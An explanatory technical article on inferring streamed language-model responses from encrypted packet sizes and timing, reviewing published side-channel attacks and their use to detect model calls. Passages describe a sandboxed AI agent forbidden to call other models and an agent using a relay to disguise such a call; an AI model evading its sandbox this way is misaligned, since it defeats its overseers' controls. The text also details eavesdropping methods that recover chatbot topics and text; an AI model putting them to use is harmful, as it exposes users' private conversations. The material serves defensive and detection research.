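# Identifying streamed language-model responses in encrypted traffic from packet sizes and timing

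## What an observer sees when a model streams its answer

Traffic analysis is the practice of learning about encrypted communication from the size, timing and direction of its packets. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that encryption hides the content but not these features. Researchers have long used them to work out which websites people visit, and more recently have applied the same methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services stream the answer, sending pieces to the user while the model is still generating the rest. An observer can't read the words but can measure the size of each piece and when it arrives. These measurements form a side channel, which leaks information through a system's behavior rather than the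 content it sends.

Most of the research treats this side channel as a threat to privacy, but a network operator may also find it useful. A company might forbid its staff to send source code to outside models. A laboratory might run an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out) inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and forbid it to call any other model. In both cases the operator sees outgoing encrypted connections and wants to know whether any of them is a call to a language model.

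An operator can identify model calls directly by intercepting TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. To do this, the operator places a proxy between the client and the server, which both accept as the other end of the connection, and decrypts everything that passes through it. This requires control over the client machine and exposes every password and private message to the operator, along with the model calls. An operator who cannot or will not intercept TLS must rely on what is visible without decryption, such as packet sizes and timing.

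A network observer's view has large gaps. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of unapproved agents on company computers, point out that a network monitor cannot tell which program opened a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script calling the same provider look identical. It also misses laptops used away from the office, and a model running on the laptop itself generates no outside traffic. Lists of forbidden addresses don't solve the problem, because many providers sit behind content-delivery networks, which serve unrelated websites from the same addresses, and a user can often redirect an agent through a reseller or a relay with an innocuous name by changing a single setting. If a relay forwards the answer piece by piece as it arrives, however, much of the pattern of packet sizes and times should survive, which is why an operator might care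 about that pattern.

If a sandboxed agent's own model runs on a remote server, a permitted model stream already crosses the sandbox boundary all day, and the operator has to detect a second stream alongside it.

### From token to packet

The client opens a connection, agrees on encryption keys with the server and uploads the prompt. The server then processes the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill, during which almost no traffic crosses the connection. After that, the model generates the answer token by token, computing each token from the prompt and all the tokens before it.

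The service puts each token, or each small group of tokens, in a message, usually written in JSON, a text format for structured data. The message typically also carries metadata, such as an identifier for the response. Many services send these messages as server-sent events (SSE), a web format in which a server keeps one HTTP response open and sends a series of small messages over it, each followed by a blank line. A minimal event for the token " rain" might be `data: {"text":" rain"}`, which takes 24 bytes including its closing line breaks. The equivalent event for " precipitation" takes 33 bytes, if the model's vocabulary holds it as a single token.

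Real events are much larger than this. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports 398 to 440 bytes of streamed response per output token in the implementations tested, based on measurements made for 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) uses an estimate of about four and a half characters per token on average for its attack. By these figures, roughly one byte in a hundred is text and the rest is framing and metadata.

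The server then encrypts the event into a TLS record, the unit TLS uses to carry application data. Each record starts with a short, unencrypted header that gives the record's length so that the receiver can tell where it ends. TCP, the protocol that delivers data complete and in order, then carries the records across the network in packets.

One token sometimes becomes nearly one event, one record and one packet, but data can be merged or split at every step. *NetEcho* (2025) describes the basic pattern as one TLS record for each token or chunk of tokens.

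The merging of tokens begins before encryption. In the 3GPP measurements, Bouazizi found about 3.27 output tokens in each chunk that reached the application. McDonald and Bar Or estimated from one to more than fifty tokens per event, depending on the provider and the model. *NetEcho* reports that providers' APIs pack several tokens into one encrypted packet as they stream. This seems to conflict with McDonald and Bar Or's estimate of one token per event for many APIs, but both can be true if a server writes several one-token events to the connection at once.

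TCP mixes the data further because it carries everything as one continuous run of bytes, without marking where records begin or end. A record too long for one packet continues in the next, and several short records can share a packet. An observer who puts the packets back in order can still read each record's length from its header, which is how McDonald and Bar Or got their sizes. The observer can't see the boundaries between events inside a record, so Bouazizi warns against applying a tokens-per-chunk figure directly to encrypted packets.

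Some services use QUIC instead of TCP. QUIC encrypts its own packets and has no visible TLS records, so the observer must work from packet sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) studied ChatGPT's web application over QUIC, where each packet carried at most 1,200 bytes of payload. A header took up 28 of those bytes, leaving 1,172 for the message. A 3,000-byte message therefore filled two packets and left 656 bytes for a third, whose payload was 684 bytes with its header. Because this pattern is regular, Weiss and colleagues could work back from packet sizes to message sizes, which they did before measuring anything else.

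Two years later, the same service's traffic looked different. Kitsul's Princeton thesis, *Peeling Back the Layers* (2026), compared ChatGPT sessions as the browser handled them with the encrypted packets from the same sessions. All the model output travelled over a single long-lived HTTP/2 connection, so it was again carried in TLS records over TCP. The packets sent to the user were consistently smaller than the maximum TCP allowed, whereas a server sending a large file would fill its packets. Kitsul concludes that the provider's serving software, more than the network, set the rhythm of delivery.

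The observer's own equipment can also distort the picture. To save processing, network cards often merge incoming packets before passing them to the computer, so a capture program there records one large packet that never crossed the wire. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study of AI traffic, found distortions in 11.5% of packets on the client side. Switching off merging eliminated the oversized packets, but some odd timing gaps remained, which the researchers had to correct afterwards.

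Nguyen and colleagues note that an intercepting proxy can decrypt the text as it streams but does not show how that text appeared as packets. To connect the two, they ran a model on their own server without encryption, learned what each stage of an exchange looked like, and then found the same stages in encrypted traffic from commercial services.

### What encryption leaves in view

The leak rests on one simple relation, which McDonald and Bar Or write as

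size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the data before encryption, the ciphertext is the data after it, and C is a small constant. Part of C is an authentication code, a short tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. The two toy events above would travel as 24 + C and 33 + C bytes. Their contents are unreadable, yet the difference of nine bytes is exactly the difference in length between " rain" and " precipitation".

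The common ciphers preserve the length of the plaintext. A stream cipher such as ChaCha20 generates pseudo-random bytes from the secret key and combines them with the plaintext byte by byte, so the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext. AES is a block cipher, which encrypts fixed blocks of 16 bytes, but the widely used mode AES-GCM makes it behave like a stream cipher. Older block modes pad the plaintext to fill whole blocks, so the observer would know each length only to within a block. Leaving the authentication code aside, the 24-byte event would grow to 32 bytes and the 33-byte event to 48.

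TLS works as designed here, since it is meant to hide content and does. Microsoft notes in its public account of McDonald and Bar Or's work that the relation between message size and record length ignores compression. If a server compresses its messages before encrypting them, the record length follows the compressed size, which depends less directly on the text. Weiss and colleagues found in 2024 that the services they examined generally did not compress, encode or pad their messages before encryption. Several providers have since adopted padding, which adds meaningless data so that the size reveals less.

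For an ordinary connection over TCP, the operator can record each TLS record's length, direction and the time it passed. The operator can also see the network addresses at both ends and often the server's name, unless the client uses a newer extension that encrypts it. The operator can use the recorded times to compute inter-arrival times, which are the gaps between one record or packet and the next, and can group consecutive packets travelling in the same direction into bursts.

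Packet sizes and timing follow a characteristic order when a model streams its answer. Nguyen and colleagues divide a single exchange into a handshake, an upload of the prompt, a processing period with almost no traffic, and a response that arrives in many small pieces. Many of their traces contained a 24-byte control packet before the actual response, and an observer who mistook it for the model's first words would measure too short a delay.

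Their recordings came from programs that call the model directly, over one connection with clearly separated stages. A browser session is messier, with several connections active at once. In Kitsul's sessions, each turn of a ChatGPT conversation triggered a preparatory request, the streamed answer, some status checks and speculative preparation for the next turn. These were mixed with start-up traffic, usage reporting and bot checks, but Kitsul could still identify the individual turns in the encrypted trace.

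These patterns appear only when the answer is streamed. A client can usually request the whole answer at once, and Nguyen and colleagues found that such an answer arrives at a nearly constant rate, much like an ordinary file download. It lacks the long run of small pieces that is the most distinctive feature of streamed traffic.

### Four questions that sizes and times might answer

Researchers have used this kind of data to study at least four different questions, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for evidence about another.

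The operator's task is presence detection, which means determining whether a connection carries a streamed model response or any other traffic, from video calls to software updates. Model identification and topic inference both start from a connection known to carry a model response. Model identification means determining which model is answering, and topic inference means determining what the response is about. Text recovery means trying to reconstruct the words of the response.

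Most published work answers the last three because it usually assumes an eavesdropper who already knows that the victim is talking to a chatbot and wants to learn what they are saying. Weiss and colleagues, who recovered text by inferring the length of each token, began by filtering the traffic for the provider's known addresses. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to spot one sensitive topic, and their negative examples were other questions put to the same model, so the training data included no connections without a model at the other end.

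*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that saw only the time, size and direction of each packet, without addresses or content. It identified the right model out of ten with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the ten models. This is strong evidence that models differ in how their traffic looks. But the test was a closed world, meaning that every recording came from one of the ten candidates, and the researchers assumed that the observer had already separated the traffic into individual interactions. Such a classifier would label even a video call as one of the ten models, because those are its only possible outputs.

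So a high score on these tasks does not show whether presence detection works or how hard it is. Presence detection is easier in that the operator needs only a yes or no per connection, not a reconstructed sentence, and a provider that hides the length of every token may still reveal that small pieces keep arriving. It is harder in that the operator has to reject a much wider range of harmless traffic than any of these experiments included.

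Correctly detecting a streamed response establishes that a model answered, but not whether the call was allowed or which program made it. Canale and Soulis count this against traffic analysis as a tool for finding unapproved agents, along with the need to train separate classifiers for different agents and providers. They also object that inferring topics brings an operator uncomfortably close to content that a governance tool should not inspect. That objection applies much less to detecting only whether a model answered.

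### Counting the alarms

To judge a detector one has to count its mistakes, and the counts depend heavily on how rare the target is. Take an invented network with 100,000 connections in a day, of which 100 carry a streamed model response. A detector examines them all:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model response | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Anything else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

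Recall, the share of true cases that raise an alarm, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless connections that raise one, is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. But precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so there are about eleven false alarms for every real one.

Ordinary accuracy does not show how many alarms are false. This detector classifies 99% of connections correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.9%. Balanced accuracy, the measure used in the ten-model benchmark, gives the rare class more weight, but it is still 94.5% in the table despite the many false alarms. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector could raise only ten false alarms in the whole day, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

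Precision and recall also depend on the alarm threshold. Most classifiers give each connection a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, called the AUPRC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number, which is 100% for a perfect detector.

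Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of true cases in the test set, which varies widely between tests. For the invented network's traffic in the table, it would be 0.1%. McDonald and Bar Or planned for 10,000 recordings on their target topic and 11,716 on other subjects for each model, and they put random guessing at 50%. An AUPRC of 60% would therefore be a weak result on their data, but on the invented network it would be 600 times the score for random guessing.

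## Recovering token lengths from packet sizes

If each encrypted message is longer than its text by a constant amount, an observer who knows that amount can subtract it from the length of every message in a streamed answer to get the token lengths in order. Weiss and colleagues named this leak the token-length side channel and used it to reconstruct text. The early steps of their procedure also reveal the pattern that an operator's detector would look for.

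### Subtracting the envelope

The smallest worked example comes from a company that carries traffic for other websites and also hosts language models. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, published in March 2024, shows a request asking a Llama 2 model to say something about Portugal, and the packets that came back. The first packet had a length of 95 bytes and carried the token "Port". The second had a length of 93 bytes and carried "ug". Taking away the letters leaves the same number both times:

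95 − 4 = 91

93 − 2 = 91

These 91 bytes are the envelope, meaning everything in the packet except the token. If the next packet were 96 bytes long, the observer would conclude that it held a five-character token.

Cloudflare does not break down the 91 bytes. In the message format it shows, the JSON around each token takes 23 bytes, including the closing line breaks but not the padding field that Cloudflare added as its fix. The other 68 bytes presumably come from encryption, transport and other metadata. The observer needs only the total, and a wrong guess would shift every token length by the same amount.

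On a real connection, the observer first has to find the packets that carry the answer. After filtering by address, Weiss and colleagues looked for patterns that mark the beginning and end of an answer, which they had learned by recording and decrypting their own sessions. ChatGPT's answers, for instance, began with a preamble of 4,200 bytes and ended with a 71-byte jump in message size. They also removed control packets and rejoined split messages. To find the envelope's size, they suggest either connecting as an ordinary user and inspecting the messages, or taking the smallest packet in the stream, which probably carries a single character such as a comma.

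The subtraction itself depends on how the server writes its messages. Some servers send each new token on its own, as in the Portugal example. Others send the whole answer so far every time, so each message repeats everything before it and adds one token. Weiss and colleagues report that all four services they attacked worked in this cumulative way. Take one of their example sentences, "I need more details about your rash.", and an invented envelope of 100 bytes:

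| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length, with leading space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Message size, token sent alone | 101 | 105 | 105 | 108 | 106 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| Message size, cumulative | 101 | 106 | 111 | 119 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 136 |

Let |mᵢ| be the size of message i, tᵢ the length of its newest token, and h the size of the envelope. If each message contains only the newest token, the observer subtracts the envelope size from the message size, so tᵢ = |mᵢ| − h. If each message also repeats the earlier tokens, the observer subtracts the size of the previous message, which cancels the envelope and gives tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|.

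The envelope's size sometimes varies. *NetEcho* describes a hosting company whose messages include running token counts, which make the messages longer as they gain digits. An observer can account for most of these changes by counting messages, and the researchers expect errors only just after the total passes from 999 to 1,000. They also found a debugging option that makes the leak worse. It adds the token's probability, a second copy of the token, and a list of its bytes written as numbers to each message, so each extra character in a token adds several bytes to the message.

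### Turning lengths into sentences

Many different texts can fit the same list of token lengths, and the number grows rapidly as the text gets longer. In the example above, "some details" fits the same lengths as "more details". Weiss and colleagues estimate that a sentence with two blanks, one for a four-letter noun and one for a five-letter noun, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions.

The researchers treated the problem as translation from token lengths to text. They took T5, a language model trained for tasks such as translation, and added a new symbol to its vocabulary for each token length. They then trained it on sequences of lengths paired with the text that had produced them. The text came from UltraChat, a public collection of generated conversations. They used the first answer from each of about 570,000 general inquiries, setting aside 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for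 testing.

The model worked on one segment of an answer at a time, each roughly a sentence. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, include the leading space in most words' tokens, so even "a" has a length of two, and a token of length one is almost certainly punctuation. The researchers split the sequence of token lengths at those points and joined any segment shorter than ten tokens to the following one. One copy of T5 was trained to reconstruct opening segments, and a second to reconstruct later segments, using the guess for the previous segment as context. Each copy produced several candidates, and the attack kept the one with the highest model confidence.

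Weiss and colleagues scored the guesses by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. They asked 100 people to judge 50 reconstructions, and most thought the topic was exposed when the score was above about 0.5, so they counted any score above 0.5 as a success. This standard is generous. One reconstruction replaced the effect of alcohol on "liver function" with its effect on "sleep patterns", yet it scored 0.66 and counted as a success.

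The headline figures of this study circulate in two versions. The preprint of March 2024 reports reconstructing 29% of responses and inferring the topic of 55%, and Cloudflare repeats those numbers. The version published at the USENIX Security conference that August gives 27% and 53%. In both versions the figures describe only the first segment of each response, although both abstracts speak of responses. The results for longer stretches of text look different:

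| Share of test responses | Preprint | USENIX version |
|---|---:|---:|
| First segment, similarity above 0.5 | 54.52% | 52.78% |
| First segment, similarity above 0.9 | 28.91% | 27.05% |
| First two segments, similarity above 0.5 | 37.93% | 44.84% |
| Whole response, similarity above 0.5 | 37.97% | 38.00% |
| Whole response, similarity above 0.9 | 5.49% | 8.83% |

The published version describes a filter that the preprint does not mention. Weiss and colleagues removed test prompts that contained all the same words as a training prompt, or that shared at least their first eight words with one. Without the filter, the model could score well on some test prompts because it had seen near-copies of them in training, so filtering should have lowered the scores if it changed them at all. Instead, the scores for the first two segments and for accurate whole responses went up. Something else probably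 changed between the versions, but the published paper doesn't say what. The later figures are the ones to use, though the attack recovered a whole response at high similarity less than 9% of the time.

Much of the attack's success came from chatbots' tendency to open with stock phrases. A model trained on many such openings can recognize one from its sequence of token lengths. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on ordinary web text instead of chatbot answers, its success rate on first segments fell to 5%. GPT-4, given the lengths and a description of the task, reached 0.07%. On questions about topics outside the training data, the full attack's success rate dropped from 53% to 28%.

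Cloudflare ran the researchers' test code and reproduced their examples, but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and other models. Its engineers also point out that the attacker cannot check a guess against the real text, and so cannot tell a nearly perfect sentence from one that is fluent but wrong.

Weiss and colleagues surveyed fifteen services and marked ten as vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Notion's writing assistant. They marked three more as possibly vulnerable and did not mark Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot. They ran the full attack on captured traffic from four services. Without extra buffering, the success rate on first segments was 53.0% for OpenAI's marketplace of customized chatbots, 40.9% for Microsoft's Copilot, 38.2% for ChatGPT in a browser and 17.7% for OpenAI's API. The rate was lowest for the API because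 it sent tokens in pairs, so the observer saw only the combined length of each pair. OpenAI's servers also grouped tokens at busy times of day, which lowered the success rate by about three percentage points for the browser and marketplace services.

Weiss and colleagues trained only on GPT-4 answers and take the Copilot result as evidence that the attack transfers between assistants. But their survey lists GPT-4 as the model behind Copilot, so the result shows transfer between two products rather than two models. All of these rates are now historical, because most of the vendors they contacted patched their systems within a month.

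### When one packet holds several tokens

Packing several tokens into each packet, as the APIs in *NetEcho* did by October 2025, obscures the individual token lengths, but how much information an observer loses depends on what the server merges.

On the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, *NetEcho* found packets whose lengths were close to whole multiples of one another. The regularity arose because each token kept its own envelope, of about 264 bytes. A packet of 804 bytes has room for three such envelopes, which take up 792 bytes and leave 12 for text:

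804 − 3 × 264 = 12

So the observer learns that the packet carried three tokens with a total of 12 characters, but not how the characters were divided among the tokens. The number of tokens is easy to infer because each envelope is much longer than the text inside it. If the server had put all three tokens in one envelope, the packet would have been 276 bytes, and the observer couldn't have distinguished three short tokens from one long one.

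Tokenizers also split words differently. DeepSeek's splits "severability" into pieces of five and seven letters, while OpenAI's splits it into pieces of two, three and seven. An observer who sees each token's length gets a different sequence for each tokenizer, but one who sees only the combined length gets 12 for both.

The *NetEcho* researchers tested how much these coarser measurements still reveal. They sent medical and legal questions to several services, with ten possible topics in each field, and trained a small neural network to name the topic from the traffic. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The network saw either the number of tokens in each group alone, or the character lengths as well:

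| Service | Tokens per packet | Counts alone: medical / legal | With lengths: medical / legal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek chatbot | One | 73.3% / 54.5% | 98.2% / 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | One to three | 72.6% / 53.8% | 93.7% / 88.7% |
| Web chatbot built on GPT | One | 11.2% / 10.5% | 92.0% / 89.2% |
| GPT-4o API | Nearly always two | 11.0% / 10.1% | 73.0% / 80.7% |

Merging tokens lowered the classifier's score by only about four percentage points on DeepSeek and by between eight and nineteen on GPT. On DeepSeek, the number of tokens per packet was informative by itself because it depended partly on the text, and groups of three often marked a new line or list item. On the GPT-4o API, 98% of packets held exactly two tokens, so the counts provided almost no information and the classifier had to rely on the lengths.

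These percentages would probably be lower for open conversation. The medical prompts asked the model to pick the most likely disease from a given list, so the answers followed a common template, and a classifier could learn which lengths went with which disease. The researchers captured packets but also rebuilt some measurements from the text the APIs returned, so their data is somewhat cleaner than packet captures alone would be.

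Their larger aim was to recover whole conversations. The attacker first uses the victim's recorded traffic to find similar exchanges in a database built by querying the same service. A local language model then writes a new answer in the style of those exchanges, using only tokens whose lengths match the recorded traffic. Another model guesses the user's prompt. The attacker submits that guess to the service, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and adds close matches to the database before trying again. The researchers ran three rounds and report an average success rate of 95%.

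That figure is less impressive than it seems, because a reconstruction needed only 50% similarity to count as a success. The stored answers that the attack retrieved at the start already had an average cosine similarity of 0.858 to the victims' medical answers and 0.843 to the legal ones. For legal answers from the GPT-4o API, the finished reconstructions scored 0.805, lower than the retrieved answers. The character-by-character match improved from 0.416 to 0.493. Scores improved much more on services that sent one token per packet, reaching 0.896 for legal answers from DeepSeek's chatbot. *NetEcho* is therefore good evidence that an eavesdropper can use grouped packets to identify a response's topic from a short list, but weaker evidence that the eavesdropper can recover its wording.

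### The pattern without the words

An operator trying to detect model calls doesn't need any of this reconstruction. In the Portugal stream, tokens of one to fifteen characters would produce packets of 92 to 106 bytes. Answers in the data used by Weiss and colleagues averaged about 12.6 segments of 17.5 tokens, or about 220 tokens. Sent one token at a time in the same envelope, such an answer would produce 220 small packets from the server, nearly all within 15 bytes of one another and none below a fixed minimum size. This pattern stands out because file downloads fill their packets and ordinary web pages mix large and small ones.

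The detector doesn't need the size of the envelope, because the smallest messages in the run show the minimum message size. It also doesn't need a model trained on the provider's answers. Several things that make text recovery harder barely affect the run. When Copilot's variable preamble hid the lengths of the first two tokens, Weiss and colleagues had to train a separate model, but a detector loses only two messages out of hundreds. OpenAI's pairing of tokens cut the attack's success to 17.7%, but an average answer would still have arrived as about 110 messages.

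A simple rule that looks only for sizes in a narrow band would still miss some streams. Cumulative messages grow from beginning to end, as in the last row of the table for "I need more details about your rash.", and only the increase from one message to the next stays small. Over QUIC, long cumulative messages also split across packets, so the raw sizes rise and then drop back. On DeepSeek's API, the sizes cluster near multiples of the envelope size, at roughly 270, 535 and 800 bytes. A detector meant to work across providers would have to check for all of these patterns. Random padding, which Cloudflare adopted in response to the attack, widens the band further.

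Neither study shows how reliably the pattern would identify model streams on a busy network, because neither had to distinguish them from those of the many other services that send short pieces of text in a fixed envelope.

Weiss and colleagues mention one such service, search autocomplete, while discussing earlier work. On some search sites, the browser sends a packet for every character the user types. Those packets travel from the client to the server, opposite to a model's answer, and they stop after a few dozen characters. But the suggestions come back as a run of replies, and a detector that ignored direction or accepted short runs could raise a false alarm.

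Other services probably produce similar traffic, judging by how they work. A live price feed sends a short number in the same JSON wrapper each time, so its messages have a minimum size and vary little above it. A remote terminal echoes each keystroke in a small encrypted message, and a shared document sends other people's edits a few characters at a time. Notifications and dashboards often use server-sent events too. Live captions may be the hardest to distinguish by size alone, because a captioning service also sends ordinary language a few words at a time, for as long as someone keeps talking.

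## Measuring the pace of generation from packet timing

Because each token depends on the ones before it, a language model must run its whole calculation once for every token. On the same hardware, successive runs take roughly the same time. A server that streams an answer therefore sends messages at fairly regular intervals, after an initial wait while it processes the prompt. Padding changes a message's size but not when the server sends it, so an operator may still be able to measure this pace even when message sizes are uninformative.

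### From token times to packet gaps

Two quantities describe the pace. The time to first token is the delay between the prompt's arrival at the server and the first token of the answer. The inter-token time is the gap between one token and the next. If the model produces token i at time tᵢ, the inter-token time is Δtᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ. An observer can't measure either one directly, because the network adds delays of its own. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, write the arrival time of a packet as

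arrival timeᵢ = tᵢ + l + εᵢ

where l is the latency, the fixed delay of the route, and ε is the jitter, the part of the delay that varies from packet to packet. If each packet carries one token, subtracting one arrival time from the next gives the inter-arrival time:

inter-arrival timeᵢ = Δtᵢ + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

The latency cancels out, so distance alone does not disturb the rhythm. Take an invented server that produces a token every 20 milliseconds (ms), and an observer beside the client who starts a clock when the prompt goes past. The latency is 30 ms in each direction:

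| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves the server (ms) | 400 | 420 | 440 | 460 | 480 | 500 |
| Jitter (ms) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Reaches the observer (ms) | 430 | 453 | 471 | 498 | 510 | 532 |
| Gap since the last arrival (ms) | – | 23 | 18 | 27 | 12 | 22 |

The server's timing was perfectly regular, but the gaps between packets range from 12 to 27 ms. These errors don't accumulate, because a late packet lengthens one gap and shortens the next. The average gap is 20.4 ms, and the error in that average shrinks as the answer gets longer. Over 220 tokens, the error would be about 0.01 ms if the first and last packets had the same jitter as they do here.

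The initial wait includes the round-trip network latency. The observer measures 430 ms, but the prompt and the first token spend 60 ms of that in transit, so the true time to first token is 370 ms. An observer can estimate the round trip from the connection's opening handshake and subtract it.

### Recognizing a model by its rhythm

Alhazbi and colleagues wanted to help customers check which model a service really runs, since a reseller could advertise its own model and secretly forward every request to someone else's. They began with 16 small open models of one to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), running on one graphics card. Larger models were generally slower, and even when the researchers told six of them to repeat an identical text, each kept a distinct pattern of gaps. They then moved the client away from the server:

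| Location of client | Average gap, range over 16 models | Standard deviation, range over 16 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same machine | 2.9–9.9 ms | 0.2–1.1 ms |
| Same local network | 3.2–10.3 ms | 5.0–9.4 ms |
| Sweden, with the server in Qatar | 57–176 ms | 101–306 ms |

Alhazbi and colleagues attribute the change in the last row to network conditions such as latency, jitter and packetization. Latency and jitter can't explain the longer average gaps, though, because latency cancels out and jitter nearly averages out. Packetization is the more likely cause. The connection ran through a Cloudflare tunnel, and software somewhere along the route probably packed many tokens into each packet. The average gap grew by a factor of 17 to 21 for fifteen of the sixteen models and by 13 for the other, which would fit packets of about 18 tokens each. The models also stayed in mostly the same order when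 ranked by average gap. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the shortest in all three settings and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the longest.

Individual gaps were far less orderly. A neural network trained on the raw sizes and gaps from the remote connection memorized its training data and failed on new samples. The researchers therefore computed 36 features over half-second windows, including packet rates, percentiles of the gaps, and measures of how predictably one gap follows another. One of them, burstiness, compares the standard deviation σ of the gaps with their mean m:

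burstiness = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

A perfectly regular stream scores −1, and packets arriving at random moments score about 0. Based on the averages in the researchers' measurements, the smallest Llama model would score −0.73 on the same machine and +0.28 from Sweden, where the steady pace had become irregular clumps. Even so, a classifier using all 36 features had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.85 for most of the small models, but between 0.6 and 0.7 for closely related models in Microsoft's Phi family.

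For commercial services, the classifier was trained on about 3,000 seconds of web-chat traffic from each of ten models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It reached a weighted F1 score of 85% when tested on another day. The score was 74% when it was trained in Qatar and tested in Sweden, and 71% when the traffic went through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypted it again and rerouted it through Germany. Random guessing among the ten models would score about 10%.

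These scores are good evidence that services differ in their traffic, but they do not measure timing alone, because about a third of the features use packet sizes. Most of the confusion was between models from the same company, so the classifier may partly have recognized the company's servers as well as the models. The fingerprint also depends on hardware. When the researchers ran the small models on a CPU instead of a GPU, the average inter-token times rose to between 20 and 140 ms. A fingerprint is therefore weak evidence of a model's identity if the equipment may have changed, but an operator who only wants to know whether some model is answering does not need a stable fingerprint.

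### When the server guesses ahead

Some servers can now generate more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The server keeps the predicted tokens that come before the first one the large model rejects, then continues from there. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, report that this can double a model's speed. Other versions take the predicted tokens from a database of text or from the large model itself.

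Suppose each pass takes 40 ms, and four passes in a row yield four, one, three and one tokens. If the server sends each token in its own packet, nine packets arrive in four clusters, 40 ms apart. If it sends the tokens from each pass together, four packets arrive 40 ms apart and vary in size. The 40 ms interval between passes is still visible in both cases, but it no longer equals the time between tokens.

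With speculative decoding, the pace also depends on what the model is writing, because predictable text produces more correct guesses. Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. The GPT-4 Turbo previews that followed were 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. OpenAI did not disclose the cause, and speculative decoding is one of several techniques that would have this effect.

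An eavesdropper can exploit the difference. Using packet times alone, Carlini and Nasr could tell with 94.7% accuracy whether a user had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers in order or for 50 random ones. The same attack was only 60% accurate on Claude 3 Opus, where guessing would give 50%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so packets no longer matched tokens one to one. But each token still had its own envelope, as on DeepSeek's API. Anthropic's envelopes were about 150 bytes each, so the packet's size revealed the number of tokens. Accuracy rose to 100% once the researchers corrected for the grouped tokens. This correction depended on packet sizes, so padding that hid the number of tokens would prevent it.

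Timing signatures can also go out of date. Over a month of repeated tests, the attack on Claude kept working, the attack on GPT-4 slowly lost accuracy, and the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly dropped to chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. A detector trained on the exact gaps between packets could fail just as suddenly.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, compared packet timing with packet size as a way to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Both methods relied on the pattern of correct and incorrect guesses made during speculative decoding. The server used a form of it called EAGLE and was more than 1,500 miles from the client. Packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time and arrival times 14.4%, compared with 2% for random guessing. Under a simulated heavy server load, the accuracy of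 arrival times fell to 6.4%.

The comparison shows that arrival times carry much less detail than packet sizes, but the two methods were not entirely separate. Wei and colleagues reconstructed the passes by adding together the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 ms of one another, so their size attack also needed approximate timing. Telling medical questions apart was also a demanding task, and noise that prevents it may still leave a model's answer distinguishable from a file download.

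### Blurred gaps and longer waits

Merging distorts the gaps more than jitter does. In the invented trace, if the server held the third token back until the fourth was ready, the observer would see one gap of about 40 ms and could not tell from timing alone whether the model had paused or two tokens had travelled together. A proxy can have the same effect on a larger scale. If it forwards data as it arrives, the original timing mostly survives. If it waits until its buffer is full, it replaces that timing with its own, and if it waits for the whole answer, the stream becomes an ordinary download. A relay that an agent might use to disguise a forbidden call could do any of these, although with the last the agent would not get a streamed reply either.

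Server load can lengthen the gaps between packets, because commercial servers process many users' requests on the same hardware and a pass can take longer when more of them arrive at once. Pouryousef and colleagues found longer and more variable gaps for some kinds of prompts, but could not separate the time spent generating tokens from the effects of serving and packaging them. A client can also make the gaps harder to interpret by running several requests over one connection. Two streams that each send a token every 20 ms would together produce an average gap of 10 ms, but the individual gaps would depend on the relative timing of the streams.

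The initial wait also varies because many recent models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, which the service may not show to the user. At 20 ms per token, 1,000 hidden tokens would add 20 seconds with almost no traffic. The observer then measures the time to the first visible token, which may be a very poor measure of how long the server took to process the prompt. If the service sends summaries of the reasoning or keep-alive messages during the wait, these have their own timing.

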